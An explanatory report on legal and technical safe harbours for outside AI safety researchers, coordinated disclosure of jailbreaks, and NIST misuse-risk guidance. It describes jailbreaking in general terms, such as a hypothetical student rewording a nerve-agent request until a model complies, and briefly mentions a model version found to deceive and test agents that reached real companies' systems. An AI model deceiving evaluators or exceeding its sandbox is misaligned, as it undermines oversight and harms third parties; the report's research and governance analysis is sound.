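In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security problems, such as break-ins to other people's accounts, and left out jailbreaks and harmful output. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbour, though it remained somewhat unclear what these terms covered.

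Protection for accounts was also patchy. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because it lets a company withdraw its promise from anyone whose findings it dislikes.

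These policies are more than two years old, and companies can rewrite them at any time. Some developers have since paid outsiders to attack their safeguards. Anthropic started a bounty programme for jailbreaks in August 2024, and OpenAI started one for biological risks in July 2025, but both companies chose who could take part.

The broadest current commitment is in the EU Code, whose signatories promise legal and technical protection to evaluators of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, but Meta has not.

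### What NIST AI 800-1 recommends

Practice 6.4 advises developers to provide safe harbours for third-party safety research. It has three recommendations:

1. Publish a clear vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how researchers should share flaws with the developer and the public, and how the developer will respond.
2. Publish a safe harbour policy that promises not to take legal action against external safety researchers, or restrict their accounts, if they act in good faith and follow the disclosure policy.
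3. Consider supporting vetted researchers, for example with access to versions that have fewer safeguards.

The second recommendation covers legal and technical protection. It doesn't require researchers to belong to an institution or have the developer's approval. But it doesn't define "good faith" or specify who should judge it, so a developer could follow the recommendation and still make that judgment itself.

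The practice covers weaknesses in a model's safeguards as well as conventional security vulnerabilities, but it applies only to research on misuse that threatens public safety or national security. It would probably not have helped the artist who investigated Midjourney. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues propose would cover him, because it extends to any flaw in the system.

In Practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to minimise institutional and legal obstacles to the red team's work, and to consider protections "such as waiving terms of service and legal liability". Such protections are useful even for an invited team, because an invitation to attack a model may not override the standard terms that prohibit attacking it. A firm that signs up for ordinary accounts to do this work should get the waiver in writing.

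Appendix B of the draft could work against Practice 6.4. It suggests limiting the accounts of people who attempt to circumvent safeguards, and a good-faith researcher's prompts may look the same as an attacker's. Developers can avoid this conflict by registering researchers in advance or restoring their accounts on appeal, but the draft recommends neither.

### The five conditions in the EU Code

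In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Measure 3.5 prohibits signatories from taking "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators because of their testing or the publication of their findings. The protection applies as long as the evaluators:

1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have express permission
2. do not deliberately view, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law and, if they come across such data, collect no more than they need, don't share it, and erase it as soon as the law allows
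3. do not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
4. do not threaten the signatory, its users or other companies in the supply chain with what they have found (disclosure on terms agreed in advance doesn't count as a threat)
5. follow the signatory's public procedure for responsible disclosure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days

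These conditions are more specific than "good faith", and the developer has no stated right to decide alone whether they are met. The fifth condition still gives the developer some control, because the developer writes the procedure. If a developer required evaluators to report each flaw within an hour, even a careful evaluator might lose protection. The Code's rule that its terms should serve the assessment of systemic risk is a reason to disregard such a requirement.

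The Code does not define "retaliation". Legal retaliation clearly includes a lawsuit, and technical retaliation presumably includes closing an account or secretly substituting a weaker model. Refusing to work with the evaluator again is arguably neither, even though evaluators often fear this most. A signatory that declined to renew a critical evaluator's contract might therefore comply with the wording of Measure 3.5.

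Evaluators may also find the promise difficult to enforce. The Code is a set of commitments developers make to comply with EU law, rather than a contract with evaluators. An evaluator can complain to the AI Office, but would have a clearer basis for going to court with a separate contract.

### Does Measure 3.5 cover uninvited researchers?

Measure 3.5 may protect only the evaluators to whom a signatory has given access, or it may protect anyone who meets the Code's definition of independence. The narrower reading fits the text better. Just before it bans retaliation against "the independent external evaluators", the measure deals with evaluators who apply to the signatory for access, so the phrase most naturally refers to them. The mention of "their access" in the third condition also supports this reading.

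The drafters probably did not mean to protect every independent user of a public chatbot. Such protection would greatly limit how developers enforce their terms, so the drafters would probably have stated it explicitly. The broader reading still has some support. The definition of "independent external" requires independence from the signatory, not selection by it, and the disclosure procedure has to be public. By its own terms, the Code should also be interpreted in light of its purpose, and uninvited researchers do find systemic risks.

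It is also unclear whether the ban covers evaluators who test a model before its release. The ban appears in a measure on monitoring models already on the market, but the phrase "their testing" has no time limit. Evaluators hired before release should therefore ask for the same protection in their contracts.

### A vetted laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory applies under Measure 3.5 and gets access to a version of a signatory's model without safeguards. It finds that the model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, reports this through the proper procedure and publishes a summary 30 business days later. The signatory may not sue the laboratory or cut off its access for reporting or publishing the finding. If the signatory cut off access and cited a security problem, the AI Office would have to work out the real reason.

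Under NIST AI 800-1, the laboratory would be the kind of vetted researcher that Practice 6.4 encourages developers to support. If the developer had hired it to red-team the safeguards before release, Practice 4.2's advice on waiving liability would also apply. But the laboratory would have this protection only if the developer chose to provide it.

### A student who breaks the terms

An unaffiliated student buys a $20 subscription and spends a weekend rewording a request for nerve agent instructions, although the developer's usage policy forbids this. The model answers on the 300th attempt. The student tells only the developer and follows its disclosure policy.

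A developer that had adopted Practice 6.4 should not sue the student or restrict the account. But its software might suspend the account after 30 attempts, before the developer had any reason to think the student was doing research. The safe harbour would then help only if a person reviewed the case and restored the account. If the developer had no safe harbour, the student would have to rely on its goodwill.

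Measure 3.5 probably does not cover the student, who never applied for access. On the broader reading, the developer might invoke the third condition, since nerve agent instructions are dangerous. The student could reply that keeping the instructions private and reporting the flaw posed no significant risk to the public. That reply would fail if the student had posted the successful prompt online on Sunday night to show that it worked.

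### A test that harms someone else

In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real companies' systems. Agents in one of AISI's cyber tests also acted against real people. An outside evaluator could have a similar accident. Suppose a small non-profit tests a model's hacking skills on a simulated network and forgets to block one route to the internet. The model breaks into a hospital supplier and causes $2 million of damage.

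The non-profit might keep its protection against the developer under Measure 3.5, because the conditions on disruption, user data and public safety prohibit only intentional acts. Its position would be weaker under a policy based on Practice 6.4. If the developer adopted the Justice Department's definition of good faith, the non-profit would have to show that it had designed the test to avoid harm, and the open route to the internet would count against it.

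Neither text would stop the supplier from suing. The developer can authorise attacks on its own systems and waive its own claims, but it cannot do either on the supplier's behalf. Since the non-profit did not intend the break-in, it would have a good defence to a charge of intentional unauthorised access. That defence would not defeat a claim for negligence, which requires only a lack of reasonable care.

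Even the commitments that Longpre and colleagues propose would offer little help. Their abstract refers to "indemnifying" research, which usually means covering someone's losses, but the proposed wording only obliges the developer to make the researcher's good faith known, not to pay the supplier. A non-profit with an annual income of $500,000 would need insurance, or a contract in which the developer agreed to cover such claims.

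The supplier might also sue the developer, who might then ask the non-profit to pay part of the damages. It is debatable whether this would be "legal retaliation" under the Code, since a claim that divides a real loss seems different from one meant to punish an evaluator for its findings. Evaluators would therefore be wise to settle this by contract before testing.

### Does safe harbour shelter bad actors?

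The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, as judged afterwards, rather than on who they said they were. Someone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure policy would lose that protection. Klyman and colleagues add that foreign adversaries will look for flaws anyway, so discouraging researchers mainly prevents the public from learning about those flaws.

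These are good arguments for a legal safe harbour. A person planning a chemical attack is unlikely to be put off by a claim for breach of contract, and a developer that discovered the plan could still sue. They are weaker arguments for a technical safe harbour, because suspending an account can stop an attacker before the model gives a dangerous answer, and judging the attacker's conduct afterwards would be too late to prevent that.

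Suppose a developer flags 200 accounts for trying to get instructions for a biological weapon, and five of them belong to people who mean harm. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to keep an account open, all five could keep theirs by claiming it. Requiring researchers to get approval in advance would reduce this problem for the most dangerous subjects. For less dangerous ones, such as testing for racist answers, the developer could leave accounts open and investigate later.

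Klyman and colleagues overstate their case when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". A researcher who finds a reliable way to extract weapons instructions has created a method that could leak, and the accidents of 2026 show that a test can itself do damage. These risks justify attaching conditions to a safe harbour, as the Code does, but they don't justify leaving the student who reports a flaw without protection.

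### Proposals for a statute

Developers can withdraw voluntary promises, and some have been reluctant to make them. According to Klyman and colleagues, several companies indicated they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

That June, the Federation of American Scientists, a non-partisan policy organisation, published the proposal for legislation in which Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to build on the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. That bill would have created a safe harbour for research on social media. It probably excluded generative AI, so they proposed adding it. They thought an exemption from section 1201 would not be enough because researchers could still be liable under the CFAA. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January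 2025.

They also proposed expanding a Defense Department programme that pays people to find flaws in AI models. Congress had limited it to security vulnerabilities, and their draft text would add "unsafe model behaviors". The change could give researchers permission and a reason to test the models the department uses, but would not protect anyone testing a model outside the programme.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* praised Practice 6.4, pointed to the organisation's legislative proposal, and argued that voluntary guidance could not replace regulation. This criticism is fair because the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to follow Practice 6.4. To protect researchers fully, though, a statute would have to stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts as well as from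 suing them, since suspension is the penalty developers actually use.

A statute could also deal with criminal law, which developers cannot waive. Longpre and colleagues note that in some places it is illegal to make a model generate certain content, even to test its safeguards. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. The proposal would protect a few approved testers and keep the prohibition for everyone else, which seems right for material that is harmful even to create.

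A statute that stopped injured third parties from suing would be harder to justify. The hospital supplier never agreed to join a test, and if it could not recover its $2 million, it would be paying for research on someone else's product. Compulsory insurance, or a rule that the developer pays first, would protect small evaluators without leaving the supplier to bear the loss.

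## How flaws are reported and findings published

A safe harbour protects a researcher who reports a flaw, but it doesn't settle who else should hear about the flaw or when the researcher may publish. Software companies and security researchers settle these matters through coordinated disclosure. AI developers have copied parts of that system, and the EU Code limits how long a signatory can delay publication of an evaluator's findings.

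### Coordinated disclosure in software

Usually, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the company that makes the software. The company reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. Meanwhile the researcher keeps the flaw secret under an embargo, which normally lasts a few weeks or months. The company then releases the patch with a public notice, and the researcher can publish the details.

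When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports since 1988. By default, it publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch exists, which gives companies a reason to fix it quickly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2010 which found that disclosure greatly sped up companies' patches.

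### Why AI flaws fit this system imperfectly

A jailbreak might work on only one attempt in 20, whereas a conventional bug is usually either present in a given version of a program or absent. A developer that tries such a jailbreak ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it work, and may reject a valid report. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes and the exact model version. The version can be hard to establish because developers can change the model behind a website without telling users.

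Fixes can also be partial, since refusal training or a classifier may stop one request but not a reworded version of it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports Google's argument that such fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and responds that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims may be true, since blocking one class doesn't stop the next. If the developer has published the model's weights, no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded.

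Flaws also often carry over from one developer's model to another's, especially if the models have similar training data or designs. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one developer may leave users of several other developers' models exposed.

Some security specialists think AI flaws need no special treatment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes but does not adopt their view that a leak of customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database command or a prompt. This view works well for leaks and break-ins but is less helpful when a model explains how to make a toxin, because nobody has broken into anything.

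### What developers accept

Piao, Li and Woods examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The companies most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Most of these companies don't develop frontier models, so the figures describe the industry as a whole better than they describe the developers that the EU Code covers.

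According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper reports that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so both have a stake in better reporting channels.

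Developers may sometimes ignore flaw reports because they fear lawsuits, since a record that they knew about a risk could help someone suing them for negligence. But ignoring a report offers little protection, because the researcher still has a copy of the email as evidence that the developer was told.

Existing reporting channels restrict what researchers can say. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has fixed, unless the company expressly consents to disclosure. A participant who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be free to warn the competitor.

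Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

### Standard reports and a shared channel

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes three proposals from a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions:

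1. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow rules of good conduct, such as protecting users' privacy.
2. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and offer researchers a safe harbour.
3. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would pass reports to the developers concerned and track their responses in public.

Some of the same researchers have since built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. They also consulted 49 experts, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

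FLARE-AI begins with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the user to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, later questions depend on the user's earlier answers. A full report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

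The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can download it or send it to developers, incident databases and coordinators such as CERT. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for someone looking for unfixed flaws.

The tool deals well with the problem of filling in the same information for several developers, but it doesn't oblige any of them to read the report or fix the flaw. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a demo and leave it to future research to measure whether it increases reporting or speeds up responses. It also does less than the centre proposed in 2025, which would have tracked what developers did.

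### Channels and bounties in NIST AI 800-1

Practice 6.3 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft advises developers to set up channels for reporting misuse and flaws that could lead to it, and to protect and reward people who report such flaws. It also recommends a formal process for resolving concerns from the public, employees and contractors "in a timely fashion", but doesn't specify a number of days.

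Practice 6.5 recommends a bounty programme for model flaws, based on those run by software companies. Because the draft's definition of a flaw includes weaknesses in safeguards, a programme that excludes all jailbreaks would not follow this advice. Researchers would disclose flaws under the policy recommended in Practice 6.4, which also covers publication. A permanent ban on publication is hard to reconcile with such a policy, but the draft doesn't prohibit one.

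### The 30-business-day rule

In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Measure 3.5 requires a signatory's public disclosure procedure to specify that the signatory cannot delay or block publication of findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary".

If an evaluator reported a flaw on Monday 11 January 2027, the thirtieth business day after the report would be Monday 22 February, six weeks later. The Code's glossary doesn't define "business day", and excluding American federal holidays would move the date to Wednesday 24 February. CERT's 45 days would end on 25 February, so the two systems give developers almost the same amount of time.

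Each developer's period begins when that developer learns of the findings. If the evaluator finds that the jailbreak also works on a second signatory's model and reports it to that developer on 1 February, the second period ends on 15 March. Publishing on 22 February could expose the second developer's users. The evaluator could also lose the Code's protection against retaliation from that developer if the developer's procedure required waiting the full period. It is therefore best to test other models early and notify all affected developers on the same day.

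Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, about three months later. If a flaw is reported on the day of a release, keeping it private for six weeks could thus take up around half the time before the next version arrives. The evaluator should test the new version before publishing, because otherwise the developer can dismiss the finding as out of date.

The exception could be broad. The Code's example of a good reason for a longer delay is that disclosure "would materially increase the systemic risk". Publishing an unfixed method of getting biological weapons advice would nearly always do that, so a developer could try to use the exception for the findings that matter most. A narrower reading is better, because an evaluator can often report that a serious flaw exists without revealing how to exploit it. Under that reading, the developer could justify delaying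 publication of the method but not the whole report.

The rule is part of the promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators, and it probably covers only those who received access under Measure 3.5. It may not cover a bounty hunter who signed a non-disclosure agreement, so a signatory could keep the bounty hunter's findings secret indefinitely while a covered evaluator published the same flaw after six weeks.

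Measure 3.5 also affects how developers can fix flaws, because signatories may not train their models on the inputs or outputs of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator's express permission. An evaluator who wants a quick fix can include that permission in the report. But if the model learns to refuse only the prompts it was trained on, it will pass the same test next time without being much safer, so the evaluator should withhold some prompts from the developer.

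### Who controls an evaluator's report

Under Measure 7.4, a signatory gives the AI Office its external evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality obligations and the evaluators' control over publication allow. Sharing a report does not imply that the signatory endorses it.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes a report concluding that a model could help a novice grow a virus. The evaluator's contract forbids publication without the developer's consent. The developer might argue that confidentiality also prevents it from giving the report to the AI Office. This argument is weak if the contract protects only the developer, because the developer can waive that protection. It is stronger if the report contains another company's secrets. Even then, the developer would still have to disclose the result, because Measure 7.3 separately requires it to report all evaluation results relevant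 to understanding the systemic risks.

The evaluator's rights under "control over the publication" are less clear. That control should at least stop the developer from publishing selected passages without the evaluator's permission, but it probably doesn't entitle the evaluator to publish trade secrets received in confidence. An evaluator that wants to publish its conclusions should secure that right in its contract before starting work.

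### Outside findings in public

The public usually learns what external evaluators found from the evaluator's own report or from the developer's system card, a document about a model's abilities and safeguards. The developer decides what goes into the system card and can reduce weeks of testing to a paragraph. In 2026, AISI's account of Zero Energy listed the conditions that made its test easier, and SecureBio disclosed how little time it had with Astra. Readers need such details to judge a result, and an evaluator has more reason than a developer to publish unflattering details.

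The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Safety Index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that grade indicates "little external input", among other weaknesses. The grade covers much more than publication, so it is only indirect evidence about system cards.

Developers can give outside findings a prominent place in their own reports. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice not to release an early version because it tended to deceive. Anthropic released a later version, which it said had largely overcome the problem. Anthropic's own tests had shown similar behaviour, so Apollo's advice may not have caused the change. The link between an outside report and a fix was clearer in another case the same year, when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported two security flaws in OpenAI's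 ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The flaws resembled conventional software bugs, which helps explain the speed.

In 2026, the US government shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged jailbreak that gave help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic then opened its cyber channel and, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, published a framework for grading the severity of such jailbreaks. The order of events suggests that government pressure achieved what researchers' requests had not, though Anthropic may have had other reasons.

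### How much to publish

The case for withholding details of a flaw is strongest before a fix exists. Criminals and terrorists are looking for jailbreaks, and members of Boko Haram have reportedly been trained in jailbreaking. A working prompt can spread within hours, and may also work on models whose developers don't know about it. Some outputs, such as a correct recipe for a nerve agent, remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the model.

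When flaws stay secret, customers may rely on safeguards that don't work, other developers can't fix a flaw they don't know about, and governments can't tell how often safeguards fail. The developer also has a reason to describe a flaw as minor, and outsiders can't challenge that description without evidence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers before publication. This seems right for most jailbreaks, because the public rarely needs the prompt. For a model with published weights, waiting for a fix makes little sense, but an early warning that its safeguards are weak would help companies deciding whether to use it.

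A general description has two weaknesses. A skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the method from it, and readers can't check whether the researcher has exaggerated. A government institute or an independent expert could address the second weakness by reproducing the flaw in private and publishing a verdict on its severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to do this for all developers, which would also stop developers from grading the flaws in their own models.

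## What the guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models tells developers to do

Red-teaming, safe harbours and reporting channels come late in NIST AI 800-1. The procedure that the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends in it starts before a developer trains the model, and has seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
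4. Measure the misuse risk of releasing the model.
5. Mitigate the risk before release.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Under each objective, the Institute lists practices, each with recommendations and examples of records that could show whether a developer followed the practice. It describes the process as iterative, because developers use evidence about one model in the forecast for the next.

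### One model from forecast to release

Suppose a developer sells a model that is good at programming and plans a stronger one. The developer first forecasts what the new model will be able to do, based on "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities. The Institute recommends widely used and well-studied proxies, because there will be evidence of how people have misused them and how well their safeguards worked.

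This developer uses its current model as a proxy for the new one. Criminals have found the current model useful for two of the five stages of a typical attack. The developer expects the new model to help with three stages, but thinks it could help with all five. When a forecast is this uncertain, the Institute advises developers to consider testing more often during development and planning for more safeguards.

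The developer then writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the resulting harm. In this case, the actor is a small criminal group that breaks into medium-sized companies and demands a ransom. The same capability may need more than one profile, because an intelligence service with far more money and expertise than the criminals could use it for spying.

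The next step is a risk assessment, in which developers estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Doing this separately for every ransom attack is impractical, so for common cybercrimes the Institute suggests starting from the harm they already cause and estimating how much the model would increase it. The model could increase harm through automation, which lets each criminal attempt more attacks; attainment, which makes each attack more likely to succeed; or accessibility, which lets more people attempt attacks.

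The Institute gives the example of a model that automates a task taking up 20% of the time an operation needs. Each operation then takes 80% as long, so the same criminals can attempt

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

times as many attacks. If these crimes currently cost $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million.

The Institute warns that the relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The additional targets may be harder to break into, which would reduce the effect, or cheaper attacks may attract new criminals, which would increase it. If the model also made attacks 10% more likely to succeed and increased the number of criminals by 20%, the multiplier would be 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65, and the added harm would be $260 million. Overlooking one of these effects could therefore matter more than a small error in estimating another.

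For rare but disastrous attacks, the developer can estimate the added harm by multiplying the damage by the increase in probability. If the model raises the yearly probability of an attack that does $10 billion in damage from 1% to 1.5%, it adds $50 million a year in expected harm. Both probabilities would probably come from expert judgment, so the estimate would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses.

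Under the second objective, a developer decides in advance which safeguards each capability would require and what to do if they prove inadequate. Our developer plans to screen requests with a classifier. If the model can carry out a complete simulated attack by itself, the developer will consider restricting sales to vetted customers. It also sets its risk tolerance, the added harm it is willing to accept, at $15 million a year from ransom attacks.

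The classifier does not stop anyone who steals the weights and runs a private copy. The Institute therefore advises developers to wait until the risk of unauthorised access is low enough before developing a model that relies on confidentiality. If that risk rises, the developer should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. This objective matters less to a developer that intends to publish the weights.

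The developer starts with tests that take few resources and moves on to ones that take more if the results are worrying or inconclusive. A common first test uses "capture the flag" challenges, which are security puzzles written for human competitions. If the new model did worse on them than publicly available models, that would be some evidence that it was not much better at finding real vulnerabilities. But it solves 70% of them, compared with 45% for the current model, so the developer tests both on a simulated company network. The new model completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the current model in none.

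How worrying this is depends on how many attempts a criminal can make before the defenders notice. A single attempt has about a 30% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 83% with five independent attempts.

The developer also hires a red team to attack the safeguards and gives it the kind of access discussed earlier. The developer estimates from the team's results that the safeguards would prevent 90% of the $100 million a year in added harm, which leaves a "residual risk" of $10 million a year.

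That is below the developer's tolerance of $15 million, but the Institute advises considering a margin of safety in case the actual risk is higher than estimated. Criminals will have more time than the red team had, and will learn new ways to use the model and get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks, but the Institute gives no formula for calculating it. If our developer doubles its estimate to $20 million, the risk is too high for a full release.

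The developer could then add safeguards, spend more time measuring the risk, or release the model to fewer people. It could give a model with strong cyber skills to defenders first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers can use the model. The Institute cautions that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that many old systems no longer receive any. A three-month head start might therefore help a bank with a large security team but do little for a hospital with outdated equipment.

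Because the Institute sets neither the tolerance nor the margin, a rival with a tolerance of $30 million could release the same model to everyone on the same evidence and follow the guidance just as closely. The procedure can therefore show how a developer reached its decision, but not that the decision was right.

After release, the developer should monitor for misuse, for example with software that flags suspicious activity for staff to review. Misuse is difficult to detect in cybersecurity because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. The developer should also plan its response to misuse, and may want to rehearse it.

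Finally, the developer should publish a transparency report on its tests and safeguards, with as much detail as possible without creating new risks. For example, it might disclose that the model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks without explaining how it did so. The developer should also share verified reports of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

### Marginal risk

The $100 million in the example is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The estimate depends on which tools the developer includes in the baseline.

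Suppose 1 out of 1,000 attempts at some harm succeeds without AI, 3 succeed with existing models and 4 succeed with a new model. The new model adds 3 successes compared with no AI, making an attempt four times as likely to succeed, and 1 success compared with existing models, an increase of a third.

In Practice 1.3, the Institute advises developers to account for alternatives already available to attackers, "such as existing models or other digital tools", which supports using the smaller figure. But it also recommends uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. If the comparison group uses no AI, the study will measure something closer to the larger figure. A developer could therefore find an increase of 3 in its own study and report a marginal risk of 1.

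Success rates also leave out the number of attempts. Suppose the new model raises the success rate from 0.3% to 0.4% and makes attempts easier, so that their number rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Successes then double from 3 to 6, although the success rate has risen by only a third. The Institute addresses this by advising developers to consider how many malicious actors there are and how often they act, as well as how effective they are.

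A baseline that includes existing models rises whenever someone releases a better one, so small increases can add up, as they can in a chain of reference models under the EU Code. If each new model adds 1 success per 1,000 attempts and every developer accepts that increase, ten releases raise the rate from 3 to 13 per 1,000. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added very little, yet attempts are 13 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. This can happen even if each of the ten models comes from a different developer.

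There is still a good argument for measuring marginal risk. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one off the market protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. A developer can't withdraw its competitors' models, so holding it responsible for the risk from those models seems unfair. Almost any useful model would eventually look risky compared with a fixed baseline without AI, including one that made no practical difference to criminals.

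This argument works only if attackers can use the alternatives in the baseline. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, or that only vetted customers can use, is a poor substitute for one that helps anyone. A developer that compares only the raw capabilities of two models, and not their safeguards or who can access them, could understate the risk its own model adds.

The simplest improvement would be for developers to report the increase in risk over both existing models and a fixed baseline. The comparison with existing models helps in judging whether one more release will make things worse. The comparison with a fixed baseline shows how much the risk has risen in total, which a government could monitor even though no single developer controls it. The Institute advises developers to update their estimates when the wider environment changes, but doesn't recommend a limit on the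 cumulative increase.

### From the first draft to the second

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Institute then put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidance to developers that publish their models' weights, and added three appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

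The second draft is more detailed about how to measure risk but mostly less demanding about what to do with the results. The table compares it with the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft from six months earlier.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected capabilities, considering the company's risk tolerance |
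| Capability tests | Test systems "reasonably optimized" for the task | Maximise the model's performance on the task |
| Red teams | Rely on independent external experts | Treat independence as one factor among several |
| Release with poorly managed risk | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it | Consider modifying or delaying it |
| Detailed disclosures | Make sure recipients are independent and can hold the developer to account | Share with other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |

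The change on red teams matters most for external evaluation. A developer that used only its own staff would have gone against the first draft's advice, but could follow the second draft's. The change on disclosure also weakens outside scrutiny, because the Institute originally wanted recipients to be able to publicise a developer's failings, and a company that buys access to the model may have little desire to do that.

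The advice on capability tests became stronger. Writing one sensible prompt arguably optimises the system to a reasonable degree, but it does not maximise performance. The cyber appendix suggests that evaluators improve performance by trying out prompts and tools on practice tasks, studying why the model failed, and then using the best set-up on separate test tasks. Keeping the tasks separate prevents evaluators from tuning the set-up to the test itself.

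The chemical and biological appendix describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It groups the barriers they face as technical, operational or motivational. A model can't provide a laboratory, but it might explain a laboratory technique or increase an attacker's motivation by making a difficult project seem manageable.

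The same appendix suggests basing access to each capability on its balance of benefit and harm. Help with reviewing scientific literature has many legitimate uses, so a basic identity check and monitoring may be enough. For help with laboratory work, developers could require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with evading the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA has almost no legitimate use, so developers may want to restrict it tightly.

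The Institute also expanded its advice for organisations other than the original developer. The second draft has a section on eight groups:

- providers of computing power
- platforms that host models
- companies that adapt models or build applications with them
- app stores and other distribution platforms
- third-party evaluators and auditors
- academics and external researchers
- government agencies
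- users and the public

A developer often can't see how others change its model. If a company removes a published model's safeguards and offers the modified model for download, the hosting platform may be the only organisation able to take it down.

### What commenters asked for

Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, made some of the most detailed suggestions on the first draft. They objected to using risk thresholds to decide whether to release a model. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, like our developer's $15 million. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable for such an important decision.

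Schuett and colleagues preferred capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do unless adequate safeguards are in place. For example, a developer could decide that if a model completes more than two of ten simulated attacks, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. The developer can count completed attacks directly, whereas it can only estimate the harm from future ransom attacks. But it still needs some idea of that harm to justify choosing two attacks rather than five. They therefore recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds.

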